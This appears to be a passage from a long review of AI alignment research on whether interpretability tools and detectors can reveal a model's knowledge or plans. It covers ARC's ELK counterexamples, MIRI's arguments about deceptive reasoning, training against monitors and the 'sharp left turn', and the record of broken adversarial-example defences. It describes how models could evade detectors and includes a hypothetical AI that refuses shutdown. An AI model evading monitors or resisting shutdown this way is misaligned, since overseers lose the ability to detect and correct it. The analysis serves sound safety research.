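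ARC also tried penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor, as a dictionary is to one language, while a human simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, for example if it models the world as a vast number of atoms obeying a few laws.

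The last proposal was to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. In ARC's example, a certain action leads to tampering 49% of the time and to a real defence of the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't understand the action and think these two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases and a real defence in 25%, but hardly ever both, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator's answers don't show this pattern. However, a more elaborate simulator could hide the pattern by using a slightly better model of the world to find out where people are wrong. If the human net has size $N$ and the predictor's has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ takes little computation by comparison. ARC called its general case against consistency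 checks "very far from watertight" and thought some check might give honesty a large advantage.

### Reading the network instead

All of these failures involve a trained reporter. An alternative is to look for a representation of the diamond in the predictor's activations. ARC's appendix on mechanistic interpretability begins with a case in which this works. Researchers discover that one neuron represents whether there is a diamond in the room, so they check that neuron instead of asking a reporter. They might pick a neuron that represents a person thinking there is a diamond, but could perhaps rule this out from its connections to other neurons. Training a reporter also works in this case, since one penalized for using more than a few neurons should find the same neuron.

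In the hard case, "there is a diamond in the room" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, at worst one more complicated than the whole predictor. An interpretation that large could compute the answer itself. It could contain a model of how people recognise diamonds, apply it to the predicted video and present the result as something found in the network. It would give the right answer every time researchers could check. ARC said that it is easy to "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

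The car signal that is spread among dog neurons lies between these extremes, because a person can still describe where it comes from and where it goes.

ARC thought the important questions were how complex interpretations would have to become and how researchers, or their tools, would decide which interpretation is right. Researchers would probably check whether their readings of different parts of the network agree, and judge in which reading they are least likely to have invented the concept they claim to find. ARC regarded these judgements as penalties of the kind it had been studying. If researchers could define them fully, they would have a plausible solution to ELK, which they could use to train a reporter or to automate interpretability. Otherwise, they wouldn't know whether their methods would still work on a more powerful model. ARC concluded that approaches based on interpretability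 and on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, here to add the reporter) were "extremely closely related". It thought a more important difference was that it held methods to a worst-case standard, while interpretability researchers studied how existing networks store knowledge and hoped to extend that understanding as models improved.

This is a good argument against trusting an interpretation merely because it gives the right answers. But interpretability researchers have other evidence, which the appendix doesn't discuss. For example, they used their explanation of the curve neurons to build new ones by hand, and these behaved like the originals. A made-up explanation would be unlikely to produce that result. The test covered only a concept that the researchers could draw, so it doesn't provide a general rule for telling real concepts from invented ones, but it does show that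 at least one useful check exists outside the exchange of penalties and counterexamples.

ARC's favourite approach was close to mechanistic interpretability. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and an honest reporter's answers should fit this expectation. Its answers might fit because the predictor has a neuron for each of these facts and a large weight between them. A human simulator's answers would also fit, but because it searches for stories people find consistent. If researchers could trace the reason, they might be able to tell the two reporters apart. ARC admitted that it couldn't yet define what a reason was, and its later research on heuristic arguments tried to make such explanations precise.

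### How likely the failure is

The ELK report shows that certain training methods could produce a reporter that misleads people. It doesn't estimate how often they would, because ARC's method doesn't require it. Christiano and colleagues thought language models might mostly think in human concepts that researchers haven't yet found in them. They called optimistic stories about this plausible, but didn't think anyone knew enough to be confident in them.

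ARC also described what it would do if it were given a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. It would train many reporters, using different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then goes wrong will most likely do so by giving the answers people would believe anyway, so even a single alarm deserves attention. ARC thought this might well work in practice for ontology identification, but expected it to fail in models large enough to do their own learning or search for plans. It had little idea how hard ELK would be for such models, so ontology identification might be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, or 5%.

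ARC's practical plan fell short of its worst-case standard, but ARC thought it had a fair chance of solving the problem that takes up most of the ELK report. The counterexamples are therefore weak evidence that interpretability will fail, but much better evidence about what a safety claim needs. A developer who says a model is safe because tools found no sign of tampering should have some reason to think the tools reveal the model's own knowledge and not a convincing substitute. Experiments are needed to find out how simply real networks represent such facts, and researchers have since tried to read truth directly from activations.

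ARC was fairly hopeful about the theory. Christiano gave "perhaps a 50% chance" that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the overall picture, though views differed among the authors. If there was no worst-case solution, ARC expected the theory to be useful mainly for showing developers what to measure and which failures to watch for. ARC had at first thought that the main difficulty was finding any training objective that prefers the translator. By the time it published, several of its ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and it was no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. It soon offered prizes for further proposals.

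### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had proposed a reason for optimism earlier in 2021. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but to predict the rest of the machine, someone needs to know only how far the gear has turned. If human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, a capable predictor should have learned them too.

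That would help with ELK because it would keep the translator short. In the invented example, the number of layers would stay well below ten however powerful the predictor became. But a short translator wouldn't by itself be enough to ensure that training selects it. People's beliefs about the diamond also help predict the world, so the predictor may well represent them too, and training could still produce a reporter that uses them.

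Wentworth later worked on the mathematics of translation with David Lorell. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they considered two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different hidden variables, and asked when one agent can be sure that the other's variables can express its own. Their answer involves a variable that satisfies two conditions. Once its value is known, separate parts of the environment give no further information about each other, and the variable can be determined from any one part alone. Temperature is a rough example. If the temperature of the gas in a box is known, the motion of the molecules on the left gives no further information about those on the right, and a thermometer on either side will give the temperature. They proved that these conditions guarantee a translation, and that no more general conditions do so without further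 assumptions.

The theorem makes the hypothesis precise, but it assumes that both agents predict equally well. It therefore doesn't settle the case of the SmartVault, which is dangerous because the AI predicts much better than the owner. *Natural Latents* partly addresses this case, since concepts that satisfy the conditions can survive the move to a better theory where the old theory already predicted correctly. Even then, the agents have to find out which words refer to which variables, which is most of what ARC was asking for. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results but criticised the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

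In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis, and gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that he is right to. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thought, interpretability would offer at best weak rules of thumb that generalise badly, and better tools wouldn't fix this.

Yudkowsky's reply was less absolute than this suggests. He expected an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't have been surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts to do with possible actions, and the worst for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", since an AI may have nothing like human effort. The diamond's location is a fact about the natural world, so his reply gives little reason to think that ARC's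 narrow question would be the hardest to translate. He expected human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) to match less well. He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about training, because he doubted that current methods could reliably make an AI aim at what its builders intend, even if a reasonably short translation exists.

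## MIRI's arguments: hidden reasoning and the limits of a detector

Yudkowsky's doubts about training were part of a wider pessimism at MIRI, much of which didn't depend on whether an AI's concepts match human ones. He and Soares raised their objections to interpretability between September 2021 and July 2022, in texts about alignment as a whole. Most of these objections are a sentence or a paragraph long.

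Yudkowsky and Soares set a lower standard for safety in these texts than MIRI's earlier writing on security would suggest. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares took the same view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), and called seeking provable safety guarantees "silly". So they rejected interpretability because they predicted it would fail in practice, which is a stronger claim than that it could fail in some imaginable case, and needs more evidence.

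### Too little, too late

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of an online chat that September, Yudkowsky predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that by the time a dangerous AGI existed, researchers would need to know whether it was plotting to kill everyone, but would only have found something like an interesting pattern of attention in layer 47. (Attention is the step in which a language model weights earlier words by their relevance to the one it is processing.)

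This objection is partly about speed. Yudkowsky thought that AI was advancing much faster than alignment research, and that the first developer to build AGI would have between three months and two years before somebody else built one too. That would leave little time to improve the tools afterwards. The objection is also that a description of one component doesn't reveal what the whole system is trying to do, and that testing the system's behaviour wouldn't settle the matter if the AI was deceptive.

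The claim about relevance was fair to the work at the time, because nobody could tell from a curve detector whether a network had plans. But researchers might be able to answer Yudkowsky's question without explaining every layer, which was Olah's middle level of success. Experiments can show whether networks have parts that make this possible.

The claim about speed is a forecast. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". He agreed that the problem looked hard and that many people were too hopeful, and said he might have sympathised with the same claims if Yudkowsky had made them with moderate confidence. He also thought Yudkowsky tended to become pessimistic about a whole line of research because one version of a technique failed, even though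 later researchers could choose a better version.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collected the anonymous views of eight team members. One agreed that nobody really knew what was going on inside large networks, but said interpretability had advanced more than they had expected in 2017. Another thought understanding would improve but wasn't sure it would happen in time. They disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the future, and neither side had measured how quickly the tools were improving. Yudkowsky didn't think alignment was impossible in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

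### What to do with a bad result

*AGI Ruin* argues that even if the tools worked and revealed that a moderately powerful system was planning to kill people, this wouldn't save anyone. The developer could refuse to run the system, but still wouldn't know how to build a more powerful one without such a plan. Meanwhile, a less careful company (Yudkowsky's example was Facebook's AI laboratory) would build its own within two years.

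Most of the DeepMind researchers who commented on this point agreed with it as stated but did not share the pessimism behind it. One thought that conclusive evidence of a prototype trying to kill people would greatly change how AI companies and researchers discussed the risk. Another hoped to use interpretability to supervise training, so that the dangerous system would never arise.

According to Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a detector would also let researchers test ways of preventing or removing misalignment. But Redwood doubted that evidence from a model's internals would be clear enough to persuade people to take expensive action. That doubt weakens the hope that one alarming result would stop the whole industry.

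Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against a plan in which one careful company checks its model once, just before release, but much weaker if researchers have time to use the detector on many models and learn what makes them safe.

### Training against the detector

The most direct way to use a detector is to make its score a penalty in training, like the penalties ARC considered for its reporter. A model can lower the penalty by no longer reasoning badly, or by reasoning badly in a way that the detector doesn't recognise. *AGI Ruin* concludes that such training partly favours each outcome. Olah and his co-authors had already warned of the second.

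Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the share of candidate models that are bad, and $m$ the share of bad models that the detector misses. Ignoring false alarms, so that every good model passes, the share of passing models that are bad is

$\frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$

If 100 of 1,000 candidate models are bad and a detector misses 5% of the bad ones, 5 bad models pass along with the 900 good ones, so about 0.55% of the models that pass are bad. If training on the detector's score raises the miss rate to 50%, 50 bad models pass, and the share rises to about 5.3%. A pass looks the same to the developers as before, but it is more than nine times as likely to be wrong.

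This calculation keeps the number of bad models at 100, which leaves out the good effect Yudkowsky mentioned. If training also turned 90 of those models into good ones, the detector would miss 5 of the remaining 10, and about 0.5% of the passing models would be bad. That is slightly better than not training on the detector. So the argument depends on how many models improve and how many only learn to evade the detector, and *AGI Ruin* gives no estimate of either. Even in the good case, the developers would have a detector that misses half of the bad models.

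One of the DeepMind researchers called the point misleading because it suggests that developers will definitely get the deceptive model, when it is unclear which model they would get. Another agreed that people should be careful, and a third wasn't sure how much of an issue it would be in practice. The team proposed experiments to find out how much such selection happens. Christiano used the point as an example of Yudkowsky objecting to particular ways of carrying out a project when researchers could choose others.

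The dispute continued in 2026. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reviews it, mainly for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", because developers who do it lose their way of detecting misbehaviour. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. People accept this when the stand-in is a rating of the model's behaviour, and Nanda saw no fundamental reason to forbid it when the stand-in is based on the model's internals.

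Nanda is right that the difference is one of degree. Someone who rates answers can also reward bad behaviour that looks good, and Wentworth objects to training on ratings for that reason. But developers who train only on behaviour can still use the internals as a separate check, while those who train on both need some other check.

### Keeping the detector out of training

Developers can avoid much of the problem by using the detector only after training. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott compared this with using it during training. In his example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, only 10% of which work, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to cheat, because every misaligned model that fails it is very similar to one that passes.

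If the developers add the test to training, MacDermott expected the chance of getting an aligned model to stay at about 10%. Models that would have been detectably misaligned would just become undetectably misaligned. But suppose the developers run the test only at the end, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea from the list. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then

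$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.1} = 1$

or 50%. Under these assumptions, only 18% of models pass, so developers would have to train five or six on average to get one that does. This could be very expensive for the largest models.

MacDermott illustrated the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it really does speak French. Bob uses the same test but gives people a chance to prepare for it by putting the sentence and the prize on a poster. The first person to see the poster looks up the translation and collects the money.

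The advantage shrinks if good models are rarer or the test is worse. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. One commenter added that the ideas on the list probably won't succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, they may all fail, leaving no aligned model to select. Real developers would also use the results to choose what to try next, which creates some indirect selection for models that pass. MacDermott acknowledged this, but noted that in ordinary machine learning it causes much less trouble than training on the test.

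A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough measures of alignment, so developers have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back. This framing seems sensible. Yudkowsky's argument gives developers a good reason to hold back some of their best detectors, but it doesn't show that they should hold back every detector, let alone that detectors are useless. Later experiments have tested how models respond to training on detectors.

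Leaving a detector out of training only keeps training from teaching the model to evade it. A model already capable of deception might still work out how to evade the detector by itself.

### Reasoning that appears later

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky gave an example of how a correction could fail once a system becomes more capable. If developers trained a young AGI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, then made it much more powerful without retraining it, he thought it would very likely realise that the answer is 4, because the methods it uses for the rest of arithmetic give that answer. He expected training against manipulation to fail in a similar way. A weak system learns not to do anything that people can recognise as manipulative, but a stronger one works out that influencing people would help it achieve its goal, and finds ways to do so that they can't recognise. Hiding what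 it is doing would also help it achieve its goal.

Soares made a related point in *Truth and Advantage*. Developers might train an AI to avoid thinking about the shape of the Earth, and be able to detect whether it came to believe that the Earth is round. But an AI that can invent trigonometry or telescopes will probably discover the same truth in another form after deployment. Dangerous reasoning that arose this way would be an example of the problem Yudkowsky had described on Arbital, which better transparency before deployment can't solve.

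One participant in the chat doubted this, arguing that superficial corrections might break but a system would need deeper ones to be useful at all. The participant also expected to see warning signs first. Yudkowsky answered in *AGI Ruin* that deception is one of the problems that appear as systems become more capable. If it is about average in how early it appears, around half of the other problems will appear only after AIs have started deceiving people.

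Christiano thought this made little difference to the overall odds. He argued that researchers can study deception in advance, in systems too weak to be dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they have lost anyway, and if they succeed, they can observe the other problems as they arise. This is a good reply about deception, but it doesn't cover an idea that first appears in a system's reasoning when the system really could take over. To catch that, developers would have to keep monitoring the model's internals while it is in use, and Soares's main argument is that the detector would stop working as the model became more capable.

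### The sharp left turn

Soares expected that some team would eventually build an AI whose abilities extended so far beyond its training that it could master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He called this sudden gain in ability the sharp left turn, and he thought the AI's alignment wouldn't extend with its abilities. He argued that a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so training pulls it towards general competence. But it can use that competence for almost any goal, and nothing pulls it as strongly towards the one its developers intended.

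He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions, let their operators remove them from a game, and learn not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes far more capable and understands that it can't achieve much if somebody switches it off. It still reasons accurately in the new situation, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

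The main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread an animal's genes, and it gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led them to survive and reproduce. When humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they kept those desires instead of adopting the spread of their genes as their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

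Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought people bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour, though perhaps not far beyond it. He also didn't think foreseeable ways of building AI required a sudden leap from safe training to dangerous use, since developers could keep training the system as it gradually improved. A DeepMind researcher similarly asked why anyone would rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations instead of training for it there.

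### Why the tools might stop working

Soares applied his argument to other people's research, including the ELK proposal, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). He wrote most of it as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them.

Soares compared ARC's reporter to someone scanning mammal brains throughout their evolution. The scans work well for a long time, and the observer largely decodes the visual cortex. Then one species develops language and abstract thought, and tools that could show what an animal was seeing are of little use for following its reasoning about topology. He expected a reporter to fail in the same way, just as the AI became dangerous. A reporter that kept up would have to understand an alien mind, which might require its own sharp left turn. People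 would then need a way to keep the reporter honest.

He also argued that most of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If an AI's new abilities similarly come from somewhere other than gradient descent, developers may not be able to correct the AI quickly by further training, even if the reporter reveals what is wrong.

In a conversation with an imaginary Neel Nanda, Soares gave three conditions under which interpretability would solve the hard problems:

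1. The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn.
2. The AGI happens to have a design that makes it especially easy to aim at a concept of people's choosing.
3. The tools give people such a deep understanding of its mind that they can actually aim it.

He doubted all three, but he still wanted people to build the tools. He expected interpretability to improve some other plan rather than to be the plan itself.

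These conditions are demanding because they describe what it would take for interpretability to solve alignment on its own. Detecting a plot doesn't require choosing the system's goal, so it doesn't require the second and third conditions. It does require something like the first, which the brain-scanning analogy puts in doubt. But a plot to take over might not involve the system's most difficult concepts. For example, an observer who couldn't follow a person's thoughts about topology might still recognise that the person was thinking about escape.

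This depends partly on how alien an AI's thoughts turn out to be. *AGI Ruin* calls them "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Christiano thought this was wildly overconfident, since AI might learn much of how to think by predicting humans. Among the DeepMind researchers, one agreed with the claim about highly intelligent systems, and another disagreed because they thought the natural abstraction hypothesis was likely to be true.

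### Christiano's answer to Soares

Christiano replied at length in the comments under Soares's July post. His main complaint was that Soares hadn't described the sharp left turn precisely enough for anybody to check whether a method would survive it. Analogies with evolution didn't say what computation the AI would be doing or why a reporter would lose track of it. ARC had already looked at several ways in which an AI might gain abilities outside the main training process:

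- It might search internally for plans or hypotheses that work well.
- Some patterns of thought might spread inside it at the expense of others, much as in natural selection.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might design and run new algorithms.

Christiano thought some of these were real problems but saw none that ruled out ARC's approach. An internal search, for example, raises much the same difficulties as gradient descent, but developers also have to get the model to align the search. If an AI that is aligned so far designs new algorithms, it will also be trying to keep its successors aligned. ARC planned to update the reporter at every step of training. Each step would start with a reporter that already understood the model, so the update would only have to account for one small change.

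That directly answers the brain-scanning analogy, in which the observer's tools stay the same while the brain changes. But ARC had not solved ELK even for a fixed model, so Christiano was only describing how a solution might keep up with a changing one. He found Soares's arguments too vague to engage with, and accepted that someone could reasonably say the same of ARC's hopes.

Wentworth objected that stating the problem precisely might be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on failures they can describe will miss the most important one. Christiano answered that he needed only examples, not a formal statement. Existing alignment proposals already failed for reasons that people could explain, such as deception or mismatched concepts. He knew of none that overcame all those difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn, so he didn't see what pattern of failures the idea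 was supposed to explain. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

The matter is harder to settle by observation. Soares wrote in advance that he wouldn't see language models learning to answer moral questions well as much evidence against his view, because he expected systems to improve on such measures before the sharp turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn might too, but he couldn't say beforehand which levels. He admitted that people who doubted him would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late, and called this an inconvenient property of his view.

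Shah, who by then led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, took the opposite view in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours. He accepted that there is some risk when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over. But he expected to see problems coming, and thought researchers could already make progress on interpretability and on overseeing superhuman systems by trying methods and improving them.

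## The record of broken defences against adversarial examples

Shah's plan of trying methods and improving them works only if researchers can tell when a method has failed. In the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, they often couldn't. Researchers have known since 2013 that a neural network can mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly after a change too small for people to notice. Inputs changed in this way are called adversarial examples. Many teams have since published defences with tests that seemed to show they worked, but other researchers have broken most of the defences they examined.

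If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a picture and $y$ its correct label, an adversarial example is a picture $x'$ for which

$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$

The second condition limits the size of the change. One common limit is 8 steps out of 256 for each colour value. An attacker usually finds $x'$ by gradient descent, as in training, but changes the pixels instead of the weights. MIRI's dialogue on security mindset described this kind of failure, which random testing rarely finds but a deliberate search does.

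### Defences that passed their own tests

By 2017 nobody had found a reliable way to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, so several teams tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. They simulated three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew the method but didn't have the trained detector, and one who knew everything about the detector.

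Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who was unaware of the defence. Against an attacker who knew everything about it, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One method trained a network to put altered pictures of handwritten digits in a separate class. The network caught 98.5% of them when the attacker ignored the defence. When Carlini and Wagner took the defence into account, every attack succeeded, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger.

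The best of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and flagged any picture on which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the altered pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They then found and fixed a problem with their attack, and fooled the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have credited the defence with a partial success. The defence did force them to make changes about five times larger on colour photographs, though people still couldn't see them.

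An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad, and the test results look the same. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this confusion all over one leading machine learning conference. They examined the nine defences accepted there that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven of them, by design or by accident, spoiled the gradient, which tells an attacker how to change each pixel. The usual attacks got stuck, but the adversarial examples were still there. Athalye and colleagues beat six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the results show how large the gap could be:

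| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under attack, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding the colour values, with adversarial training | Small photographs | 80% | 30% |
| Removing and restoring parts of the picture | Large photographs | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Large photographs | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the picture with a second network | Small photographs | 46% | 9% |

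The team behind the random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

The other two defences relied on adversarial training alone, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their accuracy below what the original teams had claimed. But even the better of the two labelled only 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, while an ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered ones right.

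Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack failed because of its own flaws. For instance, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since they could swap it for a different picture. If the success rate is below 100%, the attack needs more work before it can be used to judge the defence.

Almost no team in 2017 tested its defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence, but by 2020 nearly every team did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the better tests had led to better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them. They weakened all thirteen, and most were no more accurate under attack than a network with no defence.

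The original teams had tried to break their own defences, but they often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other attacks optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have found an image the network misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the teams had tried. All but one of the teams replied to them, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

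This record strongly suggests that a developer's failure to break their own defence is little evidence that it works, even when the developer is competent and expert reviewers have accepted the work. It doesn't show that defence is impossible. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to rule out every attack, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defences were worthless. The same concern applies to ARC's method, although Christiano wanted years of searching for failures, which would be a much harder test than most of these defences had passed before publication.

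### What a proof can guarantee

A proof gets around the problem of weak attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under any small enough change. The new classifier adds random noise to a picture many times, gets a label from the old classifier each time, and returns the most common one. Suppose the old classifier gives the top label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. No change smaller than

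$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$

can then alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 90% and $p_B$ is 10%, then $R$ is about $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. A change of size 1 could move one pixel across the whole range from 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

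The proof considers the worst classifier that could have given those answers on the noisy pictures, so it assumes nothing about what happens inside the network. ARC wanted this kind of independence for alignment. Developers have to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so a guarantee could be wrong, but they can make the chance of that as small as they like.

The cost is accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues got these results:

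| Size of change | Correct, with a guarantee | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used gets 78% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right. Certified methods have improved since. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, reviewed them in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The best method it described guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of pictures for very small changes, but only 54.6% for changes three times as large, which were still invisible to people. That method got 84% of unaltered pictures right, while the best unprotected network got 91%.

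The guarantee also covers only changes that are small by this measure, so it generally does not cover a rotated picture or one with a new object in it. Christiano had raised a related difficulty in 2018. Proving that an AI never causes a catastrophe requires a formal definition of a catastrophe, and nobody can write one. He thought this looked like a deal-breaker at first sight, but he saw some partial ways around it.

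### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood's first project aimed for very high reliability without a formal definition of an injury in a story. Its staff couldn't write one, but people could recognise an injury when they read about it. The project therefore set aside ELK's problem of judging what an AI has done. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler described that problem as one of the two main parts of alignment.

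Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled passages. Contractors then looked for injuries it missed, first by hand and later with a software tool, and a language model paraphrased some of their passages to produce more examples for retraining. The researchers set the classifier to be very cautious, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

In a test on 100,033 new passages, the final classifier and the original one, which had no adversarial training, each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. With so few misses, the test could hardly have shown an improvement, and the paper notes how expensive it is to measure such reliable classifiers by random sampling. Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to attack. The average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without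 it.

The researchers had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. They later said that they had fallen well short and regretted that their first announcement, which was too positive, had given a misleading impression. One of them had since spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimate of the chance that it contained an injury was 0.10%, low enough to let it through.

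They also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack, which wouldn't protect it against anything else. Even without any deception, a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may improve only on the test.

Redwood's researchers didn't think they had shown that adversarial training fails, because their own choices might explain the weak results. The classifier was small, and many contractors had written borderline cases instead of blatant ones. The classifier also failed mostly because it didn't understand the text, whereas the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers would take considerable skill to cause. An AI with the right aims could therefore avoid them by not trying to cause them. Redwood saw this difference as a reason for optimism, but it also limits what can be learned about a scheming AI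 from the injury filter.

### Robustness in stronger models

So far, more capable models have remained vulnerable. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They had chosen Go because they expected superhuman Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will. A February 2026 study listed in FAR.AI's *All Publications* found one type of attack consistently effective against all the major open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download.

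### From fooled classifiers to hidden reasoning

Alignment researchers connected this record to their own problem. Yudkowsky predicted in 2018 that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever an AI learned, like those that adversarial examples expose, and that a powerful intelligence could find them. Christiano replied that a big enough network with enough data could probably learn to resist small changes to its inputs. He added that an AI can avoid catastrophe without matching human judgement exactly, by staying well clear of anything irreversible.

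*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) took the comparison further. A deceptive model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody had managed to factor. Testers couldn't construct that input, but the model could easily check it if it appeared. Hubinger concluded that developers would have to look inside the model, with tools that still work when the model is trying to deceive them. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) set out eight levels of such tools. Tools at the highest level would work in the worst case, on a deceptive model, even after developers had trained against them.

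How closely the record of broken defences applies to these inspection tools depends on what is searching for ways to fool them. Athalye and colleagues ran up to 10,000 steps of search on a picture, with full knowledge of the defence. The record applies almost directly if developers train a model on an inspection tool's output, because gradient descent then searches against the tool in much the same way, changing weights instead of pixels.

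A model is under much less pressure to exploit an auditing tool if developers keep the tool out of training, although the indirect selection that MacDermott discussed remains. FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as low to medium for an auditing tool, and as high when the model learns from a second AI's ratings. These risk ratings were subjective, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

A model with long-term goals and a good understanding of its situation could also be the attacker. It would be at a disadvantage compared with Carlini and Wagner when they knew everything about a detector. It might know only roughly what the interpretability tool does, and it couldn't test one disguise after another. Many tools also examine the weights, which the model doesn't set. At best, it could influence them by behaving during training in ways that lead gradient descent to change it as it wishes.

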